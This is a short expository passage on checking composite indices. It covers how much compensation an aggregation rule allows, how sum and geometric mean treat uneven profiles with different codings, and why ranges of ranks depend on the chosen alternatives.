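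da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend such ranges as part of a four-step check. The other steps are to state how far the rule allows compensation, to compare its ranking with those of other power means, and to test how it treats uneven profiles. For the last step, one compares two profiles with the same arithmetic mean, such as 22222 and 33211. The sum gives both the same score. With the geometric mean, the uneven profile keeps 89% of the even one's score if the codes are 1, 2 and 3, but nothing if they are 0, 1 and 2. The result of this test therefore has to come with the coding too. da Silva Vieira and colleagues also want developers to publish their data and calculations in an open format, along with every threshold and the result without it.

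A range of ranks is hard to interpret without the list of alternatives that produced it. GPT-Academic ranks fifth under all five alternatives used for Composio, but the earlier test with weights between 10% and 30% put it anywhere from first to ninth. A publisher who wanted the index to look reliable could leave out the alternatives that change the ranking most, so it is best to choose the list before calculating any ranks.
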